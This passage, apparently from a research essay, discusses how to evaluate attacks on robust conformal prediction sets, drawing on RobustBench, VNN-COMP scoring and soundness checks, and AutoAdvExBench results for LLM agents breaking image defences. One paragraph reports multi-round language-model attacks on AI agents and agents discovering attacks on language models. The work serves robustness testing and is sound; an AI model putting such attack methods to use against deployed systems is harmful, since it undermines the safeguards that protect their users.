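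When a test has no useful minimum, its result describes how the system behaves and can't contradict the theorem. A low figure in test 8 or 12 would still matter to anyone who expects those attacks.

Test 4 takes a lot of computation. With 100 steps and 32 noisy copies per step, 5,000 images require 16 million forward passes and as many backward passes. At the speed reported for RCP1's large CIFAR-10 pipeline, this would take about 14 hours on one H100 processor for a single starting point.

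### What RobustBench offers

RobustBench publicly ranks image classifiers by their accuracy under attack. According to *Adversarial Frontiers*, it runs AutoAttack on each model with fixed ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that AutoAttack was still RobustBench's standard tool.

A ranking for prediction sets could reuse the shared models, the fixed budgets and the rule that every method faces the same attack. AutoAttack would need to be modified, because it stops when the predicted class changes. The ranking would also need at least two scores, since a single score would let a method trade coverage for set size.

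A shared attack can be weak without anybody noticing, so the attacks need testing too. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes AttackBench, which gives every attack the same number of forward and backward passes and measures how close each one comes to the smallest successful change that any of them found. For prediction sets, a successful change would be one that removes the true label from the set. An attack that regularly needs a change twice as large as the smallest one known shouldn't be the standard test.

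### What VNN-COMP offers

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for programs that verify neural networks. In each task, a tool must either prove a property of a network or find a counterexample, such as an altered image that the network classifies differently. Eleven teams submitted tools in 2026, up from eight in 2025, and α,β-CROWN, a verifier based on bound propagation, took first place.

A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, loses 150 for a wrong one and scores zero for "unknown", so it must be right about 94% of the time to break even by guessing. An evaluation of robust conformal methods could use a similar rule, with a large penalty for any certificate that an attack disproves.

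The 2026 competition also now requires a counterexample's input to satisfy the input limits exactly. Earlier editions accepted small violations to allow for rounding. Ladner and colleagues explain that one tool could then correctly prove a property while another got credit for a counterexample just outside the limits. If the output is wrong by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its counterexample can't count against another tool's proof.

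The organisers also test the verifiers on problems with known answers. The SAT ReLU benchmark turns 100 logic puzzles into neural networks, half with a solution and half without. SoundnessBench includes counterexamples designed to be hard for PGD to find. A verifier that declares a network safe despite a known counterexample has a bug, even if no other tool can find that counterexample.

This idea would work well for attacks on prediction sets. An evaluator could take RCP1 and leave out the ε/σ correction, or reuse the same noise for every query, then check whether the planned attacks expose the fault. If they miss the planted fault, their failure to find one in the real system is little evidence that it has none.

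Some VNN-COMP tasks go beyond norm balls. One covers sheared handwritten digits, and another covers paraphrased sentences. A third covers camera movements, though the movements in its examples are as small as 0.01 mm or 0.00025 degrees.

Cullen and colleagues noted in 2025 that the competition compares only bound-propagation methods and leaves out randomised smoothing and Lipschitz networks. The competition is therefore more directly useful for VRCP, which relies on verifiers, than for RCP1 or BinCP. Its organisers have published the evaluation platform, so other researchers can run it on their own servers.

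### Can AI agents build the attacks?

Writing an adaptive attack takes expert time, which language models could reduce. AutoAdvExBench tests whether they can. An agent gets a defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to alter the images within a fixed limit so that the defended classifier misclassifies them. The benchmark includes 51 implementations from real research projects and 24 with simpler code from a self-study course.

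Carlini and colleagues divided the work into four steps. The table shows how many of the 51 real implementations the best agent in the paper's first version completed at each step.

| Step | Completed |
| --- | --- |
| Run the defence on an image | 31 |
| Make it differentiable, so that gradients exist | 22 |
| Carry out a one-step attack | 13 |
| Carry out a many-step attack | 11 |

Most of the losses came before the attack. Some agents rejected their own correct code for randomised defences because its output didn't exactly match the original's. The same could happen with a smoothed conformal method. Keeping the noise fixed during development would avoid this.

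In the final version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that a combination of agents broke 87% of the course defences and 37% of the real ones. The best single model they name, Claude Opus 4, broke 30% of the real ones. In the first version, a defence counted as broken if its accuracy fell below half of its clean accuracy. These models are more than a year old, so the figures probably understate what agents can do now.

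Other results suggest giving automated attackers several attempts and using more than one attacking model. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) let language models attack AI agents over 15 rounds and change tactics after each response. The attackers succeeded in 7.9% to 16.8% of contests, but in at most 1% when only the first round counted. Three attackers together found about twice as many different successful inputs as the best one alone, at three times the cost. In *Claudini*, agents discovered algorithms for attacking language models, and these outperformed existing algorithms.

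Prediction sets suit this approach because a program can check the result. It verifies that each altered image is within the limit, runs the conformal method with new noise, and counts the sets that miss the true label. An agent's failure to break a defence would be weak evidence of robustness, because a human expert may still break the 63% of real defences that the agents could not.

### Three objections

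**Hidden attack types soon become known.** A hidden attack type can test a method against unforeseen attacks only once. After the designers have seen the results and changed their method, the next evaluation needs new types. Carlini and colleagues face the same problem because language models may have seen published attacks in training, and they suggest updating their benchmark as new defences appear. Evaluators can add the old attacks to the public suite to detect methods that fail against known threats.

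**Attacks take a lot of compute.** The evaluator can start with small samples and less demanding attacks, such as rotations. An adaptive attack on 500 images takes a tenth of the compute needed for 5,000. If coverage falls to 70% on those 500, the sampling error is only about two percentage points, so there is no need to attack the rest. The evaluator needs thousands of images only to measure small drops in coverage.

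Automated attempts are also cheap compared with expert time. The model fees in the first version of AutoAdvExBench ranged from $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, and running all 75 took between 24 and 56 hours on a machine with one graphics processor. An attack on a large smoothed method would need extra computation to average over many noisy copies of the input at every step, which these attacks didn't have to do.

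**No finite suite shows safety against all attacks.** The hidden tests can only give a rough upper bound on the share of attack types that would succeed. Suppose the second team draws ten attack types at random from a long list, and the defence withstands them all. If 26% of the types on the list could break it, the chance of ten passes would be 0.74¹⁰, or about 5%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 26% of the listed types succeed. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 types without a failure.

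The calculation applies only to the listed attack types, at the strengths and computing budgets used. For changes outside the certified set, an evaluator can only report which attacks failed and how much effort went into them.
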